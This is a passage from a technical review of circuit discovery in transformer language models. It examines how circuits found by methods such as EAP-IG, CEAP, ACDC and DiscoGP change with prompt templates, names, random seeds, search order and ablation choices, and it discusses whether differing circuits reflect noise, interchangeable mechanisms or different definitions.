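Branch A moves most during the second step, when the output doesn't respond to it. It changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 in total, while branch B changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these values. EAP-IG gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and B a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it ranks the less important branch first.

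Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always orders branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and the example shows that the EAP-IG score can order them incorrectly. A transformer's output is not such a sum, because later layers combine and transform what earlier ones add to the residual stream. The theorem therefore describes a minimum requirement for a good score but does not guarantee a correct ordering in a real model.

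In the experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues used, so too few steps are unlikely to explain the difference. A method could also get high overlap by returning the same edges for every task, so Wu and colleagues checked the circuits' faithfulness. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but not consistently more so. Their explanation for the lack of consistent improvement is that the score follows activations along the original path, whereas ablating the excluded edges pushes the activations off it.

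A more accurate score is not necessarily more stable. In the example, EAP-IG makes the same error every time, and a constant error would produce very stable circuits. The error lowers the overlap only if it differs from prompt to prompt. It probably does, because the way u moves along the path depends on the prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest that greater accuracy is the likely explanation for the greater stability, but the theorem does not cover sampling.

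### Different templates, different circuits

The researchers kept templates apart in those experiments because they had found that circuits for the same task can differ between templates. They had used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates. For subject-verb agreement, the templates included openings like "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", where the verb has to agree with "parent". In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, but the overlap between the groups was almost zero.

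Noise alone would make circuits from single prompts differ within a template as well, so the high overlap within groups suggests that the template affects the circuit. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and for IOI, and they cite Franco and colleagues, who observed this dependence with another discovery algorithm. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because the circuits had 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph, and still missed the faithfulness target that the researchers set for the comparison.

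Circuits for different templates are not always so sharply separated. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on models for Python code, with one task about closing quotation marks and another about what follows "else" and "elif". When circuits contained about 5.2% of the edges, the mean overlap between prompts from different templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 across models and tasks, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of that size. The circuits therefore differed between templates but had a good deal in common. Some of the models had most of their weights fixed at zero to make circuits smaller and clearer, but their circuits still differed between templates.

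If templates use different edges, an average over all prompts describes a mixture. Suppose half the prompts follow template A and half follow template B. Edge p has an effect of 1.0 on A and none on B, edge q has no effect on A and an effect of 1.0 on B, and edge r has an effect of 0.6 on both. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With a cutoff at 0.55, the circuit contains only r, even though p is the most important edge for A and q for B. If 70% of the prompts followed A instead, p's average would rise to 0.7 and the circuit would include it. An edge that helps on A and hurts on B could average to zero, because CEAP averages the signed scores before ranking them by absolute value. The circuit therefore depends on the proportions of the templates, which researchers often set without much thought when they write the dataset.

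Averaging may also reconcile these results with the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They compared circuits for whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Two datasets with a similar mix of wordings can have similar averages even if the prompts in each use quite different edges. Paraphrasing may also change a prompt less than switching templates does, for example if it leaves the sentence's grammar intact.

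Checking a circuit's faithfulness prompt by prompt can be a misleading way to detect a mixture. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, which is close to zero for some prompts. If the full model's effect is 0.01, an error of 0.2 is 20 times the effect, though it may be unremarkable in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues found errors of about this relative size even when they discovered a circuit for each prompt individually, and they trace the extreme cases to such small denominators. They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. This gives a steadier figure, but it can hide a template on which the circuit fails.

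A more direct check is to use the circuit from one prompt on another. Wu and colleagues did this with the two agreement prompts quoted above. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared about 164 edges, roughly ten times as many as random circuits would. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the incorrect ones. The prompt's own circuit reduced this margin to 0.07, and the circuit from the "senators" prompt reversed it to −0.22. The "teachers" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt, with a margin of 0.26 compared with the full model's 0.35. This pair shows that a circuit can fail badly on another wording of the same task, but not how common such failures are.

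Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Their pessimism goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since thirty agreement templates fell into two groups, and a small number of groups might cover most wordings used in practice. Researchers can't assume this in advance, so they need to test a circuit found with one set of templates on others before applying it to the whole task.

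### Changing only the names

A circuit can change even when the prompts keep the same template. Chen and colleagues ran EAP on IOI several times and changed only the names, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, keeping the number of tokens the same. EAP makes no random draws, so the differences between the circuits had to come from the names. The circuits overlapped less as the researchers increased k, the number of edges to keep.

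The fall in overlap is informative because two random circuits would overlap more as they grew. A plausible explanation is that a few edges score far above the rest and reappear whichever names the prompts use. As k increases, the cutoff reaches edges with similar scores, and small changes determine which ones are included.

Chen and colleagues argue that if one privileged mechanism carried out the task, its circuit should not depend on the names. This holds for an ideal method, but EAP is a rough approximation, and its circuits performed relatively poorly on IOI in their experiments. The names might change how the model computes the answer, or they might only change the error in EAP's gradients. Exact patching on the same prompts would help distinguish these possibilities. Without that test, the result mainly shows that an EAP circuit from one set of names should not be treated as the circuit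 for the template.

### Which kinds of variation would more data cure?

The best direct evidence on dataset size comes from image models. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The clean input is a photograph, and the corrupted input is the same photograph with the object removed and the gap filled in. For each of ten object classes, such as churches and golf balls, they found 20 circuits, each from a different sample of 128 images.

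Circuits for the same class had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues also computed each edge's inclusion frequency over the 20 runs and sorted the edges into three bands:

- stable, in more than 90% of runs
- borderline, in 50% to 90%
- unstable, in fewer than 50%

About 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. This figure presumably counts only edges that at least one run selected, since the circuits keep a small part of the graph. Most edges from attention heads were unstable.

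The researchers then repeated the analysis with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images per circuit. The overlap rose at every step, so at least part of the disagreement at the smaller sizes came from having too few images. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can perform the same function. The two explanations are compatible, because when two edges are interchangeable, a small difference between samples can determine which one the algorithm deletes. But if the algorithm makes no random choices, the deletion depends on the sample, and larger samples should lead to the same deletion more often.

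Three sources of variation are therefore at work in these studies, and they respond differently to more data.

**Too few prompts.** This is the source that more data cures, except for edges very close to the cutoff.

**Error in the score approximation.** More data removes only the part of the approximation error that varies from prompt to prompt. In the example with branches A and B, EAP-IG scores A too high on every prompt of that kind, so a larger dataset would only lead it to select A more consistently. The overlap would rise towards 1, which an analyst could easily mistake for success. Correcting the error requires a better score, such as CEAP, or exact patching of the edges near the cutoff.

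When prompts really do differ in how the model processes them, the averages and the circuit still stabilize with enough data. But the resulting circuit is a mixture that depends on which templates are in the dataset, and it may not describe any one template well. Two research groups with different mixes of templates could therefore find different circuits, each of them stable. To check whether the templates explain the disagreement, they would have to run the discovery separately for each template and compare the results.

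## How much does a circuit change with search order, random seed and analysis settings?

A circuit can change even when the prompts stay the same, for example when ACDC visits edges in a different order. If either of two edges, A and B, is enough for a later node to work normally, ACDC deletes the one it visits first and keeps the other. The two resulting circuits are equally faithful, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the other edge would have worked just as well.

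### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an OR arrangement and compare it with two others. In an AND arrangement the node needs both edges, and in an ADDER arrangement each edge contributes its own amount. They built all three into a toy transformer with two heads. Edges A and B each carry a value of 1, except that B carries 1.5 in the ADDER, and ablation sets an edge's value to zero. The output depends on the sum x of the two values:

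OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

AND: max(0, x − 1)

ADDER: x

| Arrangement | Both intact | Only A intact | Only B intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Most discovery methods use noising, which starts from the clean run and corrupts one edge at a time. In the table, this means starting from "both intact" and losing one edge. The output drops for AND and ADDER but not for OR, so noising misses the OR edges. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. It detects the OR and ADDER edges but misses the AND edges.

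When two edges form an OR arrangement, meaning either one is enough to produce the output, noising misses one or both of them, depending on the method. ACDC keeps one edge, and the visiting order determines which. Edge Pruning also keeps one, because the circuit needs one edge to be faithful and the sparsity penalty removes the other. The starting values of the masks determine which edge it keeps. EAP misses both, because it measures the gradient with both edges intact, where a small change to either edge has little effect on the output.

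This last result does not hold for EAP-IG. If both values fall together from 1 to 0, the OR output stays at 1 for the first half of the path and then declines. The average gradient is one half, so each OR edge scores 0.5 in absolute value. The AND edges also score 0.5, and the ADDER edges score 1 and 1.5. EAP-IG therefore detects all six edges, but a strict cutoff would exclude the OR and AND edges first. In a real transformer, the values may not fall at the same pace, so the scores could be less even.

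There is some evidence that GPT-2 small contains OR arrangements. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with both noising and denoising, and labelled an edge as OR if only denoising found it. Removing one of these edges had little effect on the output. OR edges entering the same head mostly came from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, as one would expect if those heads can substitute for each other.

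The researchers then combined the two directions, for example by adding ACDC's two changes in KL divergence for each edge. For each method, they found 30 circuits using different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combination lowered the average disagreement by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Even the drop of 90 is modest, since it means that two circuits share only about 45 more of their 1,000 edges. The researchers report only the reductions, so it is unclear what fraction of the total disagreement they removed. The Edge Pruning figure may also overstate the role of OR arrangements, because the researchers averaged two separately trained masks for that method, and averaging reduces random variation whatever its cause.

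Combining the directions can also fail when arrangements are nested. Suppose the output requires edge C and at least one of A and B. Corrupting A in the clean run changes nothing because B is enough, and restoring A in the corrupted run changes nothing because C is still missing. A method that scores edges one at a time would therefore miss A in both directions. The theoretical analysis excludes this case by assuming the node feeds directly into the output.

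### Reordering the heads in ACDC

Chen, Jin and colleagues measured how much the visiting order matters on a real task, IOI. ACDC has to work backwards through the layers, but heads in the same layer operate in parallel, and ACDC visits them in numerical order by default even though their numbering is arbitrary. The researchers changed only this order and ran ACDC with τ = 0.00398 under two kinds of ablation.

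| Ablation | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Mean circuit size | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-prompt values | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.50% |

When ACDC replaced activations with corrupted-prompt values, about half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every search order tested. When it used zeros, only 14% did. Edges that ACDC selected at least once appeared in an average of 58% of runs with corrupted-prompt values and 32% with zeros. These averages are the mean circuit size divided by the number of distinct edges selected across all runs.

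Chen, Jin and colleagues do not state how many orders they tried. The number matters because each additional run can only shrink the set of edges common to all runs and enlarge the set found in at least one. The ratio of the two sets' sizes, 174/608 or 0.29, is therefore the lowest Jaccard index that any two of these circuits could have, and a typical pair probably overlaps much more. Chen, Jin and colleagues also report that reordering did little harm to the circuits' quality, so a researcher would not detect the problem from an accuracy score.

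Circuits are less stable under zero ablation, plausibly because zeros remove everything an edge carries, including information that the clean and corrupted prompts share. Many more edges then have some effect, and more of them lie near the threshold.

Order dependence can also arise without an OR arrangement, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. If two edges contribute equally and independently to the same logit, and deleting either one alone raises the divergence by 0.002, ACDC deletes whichever it visits first, since 0.002 is below the threshold of 0.00398. Deleting the other as well would double the change in the logit and raise the total divergence to about 0.008. That increase of about 0.006 is above the threshold, so ACDC keeps the second edge. This is an ADDER arrangement with no redundancy, yet the order determines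 which edge stays, so the reordering test can't distinguish it from an OR arrangement.

### Random seeds and the loss function

In learned-mask methods, changing the random seed can change the circuit, much like changing the visiting order in ACDC. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI and the docstring task (completing Python documentation), using several seeds and two loss functions.

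| Task | Loss | Minimum Jaccard index | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Mean size | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

The full-distribution loss is Edge Pruning's original KL divergence, which requires the circuit to reproduce the probability of every possible next word. After "John gave a drink to", that includes words such as "the" and "her" as well as the two names. The task loss rewards the circuit only for predicting the right answer. Many more sets of edges can meet this looser requirement, so different seeds can more easily produce different circuits.

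The higher overlap under the full-distribution loss is not clearly an improvement. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that this loss retains edges that preserve the model's overall output rather than edges specific to the task. Consistent with this explanation, the full-distribution circuits in the table are larger but less accurate, most clearly on the docstring task.

The value of 0.064 is for the least similar pair of IOI circuits. It is well above the 0.005 expected for random circuits of this size, but within the range that Hanna and colleagues found for circuits from different tasks. But it can't be typical. With only two runs, the minimum would be 35/644, or 0.054, so there must have been at least three. Three circuits of 320 edges that all overlapped this little would contain about 880 different edges, whereas all the runs together contained 644, so some pairs must have been much more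 alike.

High accuracy does not help to choose between circuits from different seeds. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them. DiscoGP has the same problem as Edge Pruning, since 20 runs on IOI had only 20 edges in common.

### Scoring method, aggregation and ablation

Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The combinations differed in three respects:

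- the scoring method, which was EAP, one of two versions of EAP-IG, or a shortcut that averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted endpoints
- whether to sum the scores over prompts or take their median
- the ablation, which used corrupted-prompt values or one of two kinds of average

For each task, they measured each circuit's overlap (Jaccard index) with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.071 on IOI, 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.531 on subject-verb agreement. They conclude that the EAP variants pick out different artefacts of noisy scores rather than converging on the same circuit.

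The IOI figure looks dramatic partly because all seven circuits are tiny, with between three and 12 edges. The median circuit has six edges, and the one that overlaps least with it has nine. They share one of their 14 distinct edges, so the index is 1/14, or 0.071. A second shared edge would have more than doubled it, to 2/13, or 0.154.

The index can also be low because two circuits differ in size, even if they don't conflict. For the base version of Llama, the endpoint shortcut returned an IOI circuit of 448 edges that contains all seven edges of the median circuit, so the index is 7/448, or 0.016. Counting how many of the smaller circuit's edges appear in the larger one would distinguish this case from a real disagreement. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned model, for example, the 28-edge median circuit contains all 16 edges of one circuit but only three of the 10 edges of another.

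It is also doubtful that these circuits are competing explanations of the behaviour. Five of the seven settings ablate with corrupted-prompt values. On IOI, each of the five circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, although they ranged from three to 12 edges. On Greater-Than, each disagreed on 20% of prompts, with between 10 and 23 edges. If the error stays the same whichever edges a circuit contains, those edges may contribute very little to the output. The comparison shows that the settings change the list of edges, but it is weaker evidence that they produce different working circuits.

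In a broader test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the settings and the type of data resampling together and collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. About half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only four appeared in more than 80%. The edge from the layer-10 MLP block to the output was the most frequent, appearing in 91.5% of the circuits.

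### Changing the size of the perturbation

Another setting is how the corrupted prompt is made. Instead of writing one, a researcher can add random noise to the clean prompt's token embeddings. Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The Jaccard index between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs of circuits were much more alike than others.

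A possible explanation is that weak noise leaves most of the task information in place, while strong noise destroys nearly all of it. At intermediate amplitudes, the outcome may depend on which noise sample the researcher draws. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a range of amplitudes to see whether a mechanism appears across the whole range or only in a narrow part of it.

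### Which differences count as instability?

The noise experiment varied both the random draw of the noise and its amplitude. Two draws at the same amplitude are equally good versions of the same experiment, so any difference between their circuits is unwanted variation. Changing the amplitude changes the experiment itself, so circuits found at different amplitudes can differ and both be correct. A component that responds to small disturbances may not be the one that matters when the input changes completely.

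The order of heads within a layer and the random seed are scientifically arbitrary, so if the circuit depends on them, a single run gives an incomplete answer. When the prompts, metric and ablation are the same, EAP and EAP-IG approximate the quantity that exact patching measures. Disagreements between the methods are then due to approximation error, and exact patching can settle them.

The ablation, the metric and the corrupted prompt, by contrast, define what "responsible for the behaviour" means. Ablating with corrupted-prompt values identifies the edges that carry the difference between the two prompts, while ablating with zeros identifies everything the circuit needs to function, including edges that carry grammar or position. The gap between 353 and 2,195 edges in the ACDC test comes largely from this difference in definition and should not count as instability, but the variation between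 search orders within each row of that table should.

Noising measures what the model loses without an edge, while denoising measures what the edge can restore by itself. The choice between a mean and a median can also change whether an edge is included. If an edge has an effect of 1 on 40% of the prompts and none on the rest, its mean effect is 0.4 and its median effect is zero. A researcher interested in the typical prompt might reasonably leave the edge out.

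In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) listed sensitivity to the metric and the type of intervention among the drawbacks of automated circuit discovery. To avoid both choices, they trained a small network to compress the outputs of attention heads into discrete codes, and selected the heads with many codes that occurred only on prompts where the task applied. Their method still needs contrasting prompts, and its performance depended on how they wrote those prompts.

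The distinction affects how an analyst should combine runs. Pooling over seeds or search orders gives the chance that a component is selected under an arbitrary choice of seed or order. A frequency pooled over ablations is harder to interpret. In the collection of 330 circuits, an edge with a frequency of 50% might appear in every circuit under one ablation and in none under another, or its selection might vary at random under both. Reporting a separate frequency for each ablation would distinguish these cases.

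### Pruning in several orders

One response to order dependence is to try several orders. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) did this for a small transformer that predicts radar readings from recordings of a person's movements. The paper searched for the components that make the predictions follow the Doppler law, which relates speed to radar frequency. Its algorithm adds components one at a time until the circuit reaches a target score. It then prunes the added components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting circuit, breaking ties by score. With the target set at 90% of the model's score, the final circuit had nine of the 18 components.

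This procedure reduces the risk that one unlucky order leaves many unnecessary components in the circuit. It guarantees that no single component from the latest round of additions can be removed without missing the target, but a smaller circuit may still exist. It also does little for the OR example, where every order leaves exactly one edge. Because the results are the same size, the algorithm reports one edge and discards the evidence that the other would have worked.

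Keeping the results from every search order would preserve evidence of interchangeable edges. If two edges are interchangeable and the order is random, each survives half the time. The chance that eight orders all keep the same edge is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%, so eight runs would almost certainly reveal both edges. Larger groups need more runs. If any one of eight edges is enough, each survives in one order out of eight on average, and eight orders have a 34% chance of missing a given edge.

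An edge with a low inclusion frequency across search orders could be one of many substitutes, or it could be near the threshold. Comparing the circuits from different runs can help tell these cases apart, because a group of perfect substitutes contributes exactly one edge to every circuit. Such patterns would be much harder to find among thousands of edges than in the radar model, whose 18 components have only 262,144 possible subsets. For GPT-2 small, each additional order also requires another full run of ACDC.

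## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits for the same behaviour can differ for at least three reasons. The network may have one mechanism, which the discovery method recovers with errors. The network may contain many interchangeable circuits, and each run finds one of them. Or the circuits may come from methods that measure different things. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

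If there is one mechanism and the rest is noise, circuits should become more alike as the samples grow. The components that most runs select should be able to do the task by themselves, and those that only some runs select should matter little. If circuits are interchangeable, a circuit found on one set of prompts should also work on another, and the network should still do the task when any single component is removed. Runs with different seeds or search orders might never converge on one circuit, however much data they used. If the methods measure different things, circuits should differ most when the settings change. They should also behave differently, for example by succeeding on different prompts.

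### When more data cannot help

Interchangeable circuits are an example of what statisticians call non-identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

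They tested this on networks small enough for them to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many of its subgraphs reproduced the output without error. For any one of these circuits, several different sets of logic gates fitted the neurons' activations equally well. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that implemented them. Under intervention, each algorithm perfectly matched more than one set of neurons.

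XOR has only four possible inputs, so no further data could rule out any of these circuits. The result shows that the usual standards can fail to single out one circuit. But the networks were tiny and were not transformers, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in a language model.

Estimator variance means that a method's output changes from one sample, seed or search order to the next. It can occur without non-identifiability. For example, the k edges with the highest average EAP-IG scores over all possible prompts form a definite set, barring ties, but small samples will give different estimates of it. Non-identifiability can also occur without estimator variance. If either of two edges is enough for a task, ACDC with a fixed search order may keep the same one every time, even though the other would be just as valid.

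A high Jaccard index across resampled datasets therefore does not show that a circuit is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as parameters that researchers estimate from a network's computations. It similarly argues that measuring sampling variability is only part of estimating them, because they may not be identifiable.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

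Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for both problems in Pythia, a family of open language models, using five sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the same five words again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands. The copying rule was the same in every condition, so any difference between the circuits comes from the choice of words or from the method.

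They drew three datasets per condition and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits. The last column shows how much of the full circuits' accuracy remained with only the edges common to all five conditions.

| Model | Same band, different data | Different bands | Accuracy kept by the common edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
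| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Changing the band lowered the overlap by 0.013 to 0.032. Most of the disagreement already existed between circuits from two datasets in the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band.

The circuits nevertheless did the task about equally well. A circuit from one dataset was about as accurate on a second dataset from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. On other bands, accuracy was on average only two or three percentage points lower. The one larger exception was in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute this to the larger size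 of the circuits for rare words. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

Pythia-1.4B's circuits may still share a mechanism despite the low figure of 14%, because requiring an edge to appear in every condition is a strict test. If noise alone caused a useful edge to be missed in 20% of circuits, the edge would appear in all five conditions only 33% of the time, but in at least three of them 94% of the time. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges found in at least three conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The corresponding core for subject-verb agreement did about as well as the full circuits in all five models.

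This is good evidence for a shared core, though the core is nearly a full circuit rather than a small part of one. In the agreement task, the cores had between 28 and 367 edges, depending on the model, while the average circuit had between 30 and 386.

The edges outside the core also look much like noise. When the researchers ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, edges found in only one condition mostly fell at or beyond the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while edges common to all conditions ranked well inside it. ACDC and EAP-IG are different methods, so the ranking is partly independent evidence that the unstable edges are borderline.

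The circuits had more in common at the level of heads. Models copy repeated sequences mainly with two kinds of head. Previous-token heads pass information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use it to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed. Both kinds were concentrated among the edges shared by all conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges involved all 25 heads that showed the induction attention pattern. The circuits therefore seem to share their main heads and differ more in the connections between them.

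### Could the tests have missed a difference?

To check that the tests behind this negative result can detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks.

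The circuits ACDC found for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules (circuit size alone would give 0.14). Components specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two separate mechanisms. But these two were about as different as mechanisms can be, so the control does not show that the tests would detect partial specialisation in an ordinary language model.

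In the main experiment, the researchers tested for specialisation by adding edges from one band's circuit to the common edges and measuring the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own band and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the circuit's own band.

They describe the added edges as those found in only one band. But in every model the own-band gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, and they also report that edges unique to one band add almost nothing. Most likely, the test restored all of a circuit's edges outside the common set. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer between bands but provides no separate evidence about the edges unique to a band.

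The remaining own-band advantage was small, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, but statistically significant in all five models. The smallest advantage the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The researchers attribute the advantage to ablating with corrupted-prompt values, because it nearly disappeared when they ablated with zeros instead.

That argument works for Pythia-160M, where the added edges still raised accuracy by 12.7 points on every band. In the three larger models, zero ablation left the circuits barely able to do the task. The added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, so there was almost no advantage to measure. With averages in place of zeros, the own-band advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, which is larger than the original advantage but not significant. A small amount of specialisation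 by word frequency is still possible.

The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, such as the last layer of Pythia-160M. By then the residual stream probably contains the answer, so the test shows that the model represents answers the same way across bands but reveals little about how it reached them.

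The result also depends on whether the faithfulness test is strict or loose. The edges common to all conditions gave Pythia-1.4B an accuracy of about 0.12 under the strict test and about 0.97 under the looser one, which also keeps the unselected outgoing edges of the same nodes. The looser test therefore restores most of the connections on which the circuits differ. A researcher who used it would conclude that the shared edges are sufficient, and could not tell whether two circuits with the same nodes have different edges.

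### Circuits that avoid each other

If a network contains many interchangeable circuits, a search that avoids the ones already found should still succeed. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched in this way for sheaves, subgraphs that do the task with everything else set to zero. They added a penalty on overlap to DiscoGP's loss:

overlap penalty = (λ / E) · Σ σ(l)

Here E is the number of edges in the graph, and the sum runs over the edges of earlier sheaves. The term σ(l) is between 0 and 1 and increases with an edge's tendency to stay on, so it acts as a penalty for reusing an edge. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

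The two IOI circuits with a Jaccard index of 4.1% are sheaves found this way, and both chose the right name on every prompt. On eight other tasks and task variants, pairs of sheaves were at least 91% accurate and had indices between 5% and 11%. This is strong evidence that more than one small set of edges can do the same task.

The two IOI sheaves share 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. Without the penalty, two sheaves from different seeds had an index of 18.5%, which Chen, Jin and colleagues describe as substantially higher than chance.

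The results of 20 runs differ even more from chance:

| | Shared by all 20 sheaves | Found in at least one | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 20 | 6,560 | 987 |
| With overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 |
| Random edges, same sizes | 0 | about 14,000–15,000 | 929–987 |

The expected number of edges shared by all 20 random circuits is about 10⁻²⁶. The sheaves also contained, together, about half as many different edges as random circuits would. Some of the shared edges may appear in circuits for almost any task, so they are not necessarily specific to IOI.

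Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain why the intersection shrinks, because every sheaf is accurate. The accuracy shows that most edges are individually dispensable. But a single mechanism with many borderline edges would also make the intersection shrink. An edge that appears in 80% of runs has only a 1.2% chance of appearing in all 20, so a group of 500 such edges would contribute about six to the intersection. With the overlap penalty, the intersection fell to 11 edges by the sixteenth run and stayed there for the remaining four, which suggests that the search could hardly avoid those edges.

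The paper's suggestion that the two low-overlap sheaves are separate mechanisms running side by side is also doubtful. Removing the first sheaf's edges from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. If the second sheaf were an independent route, it should have kept working. Either it needs some of the 96 shared edges, or it works only when many other edges are off. The completeness term in DiscoGP's loss contributes to the drop in accuracy.

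The search might also construct circuits that the intact model does not use. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Running the repulsion method on an untrained network would show how easily it can build a working sheaf where there is no learned mechanism.

### Why should such circuits exist?

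Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits are to be expected. They assume that each edge has a fixed effect on the output and that the effects add up. There are so many possible circuits that some of them must have nearly equal totals. Suppose that each of N prompts has a single output number and that no edge's effect is larger than the tolerance for calling two totals equal. Two different circuits of s edges must then match on every prompt if

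(number of ways to choose s edges out of E) > (2s + 1)ᴺ

The proof uses a simpler graph than the experiments, with one edge for each head and MLP block. This gives E = 156 for GPT-2 small, so the guarantee covers at most 21 prompts, whatever the value of s. Matching circuits may well exist for more prompts than that, and a graph with more edges would raise the limit. But guaranteeing that the matching circuits also overlap little requires a stricter condition.

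A larger gap in the argument is that two circuits can match each other without either matching the full model. The proof rules this out by assuming that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. The theorem makes interchangeable circuits plausible, but the evidence that they do the task comes from the experiments.

### The three-edge core

The edges that all sheaves share might still form an essential core. For IOI, a circuit of only the 11 shared edges was more than 90% accurate. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched those edges for the smallest working subset and found three that reached 86.7%. These three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

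The researchers then deleted these edges from the full model:

| Edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The researchers correctly conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but the joint deletions show that the model depends on the three edges as a group. Deleting them from the sheaves found with the overlap penalty also reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, DiscoGP found no IOI sheaf with accuracy above 80%.

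It is puzzling that deleting any two edges does so much damage, because cutting one link of a chain already blocks it and cutting a second should change little. The edges may also be important for other routes, but the table alone does not explain the damage. The accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually prefers the wrong name.

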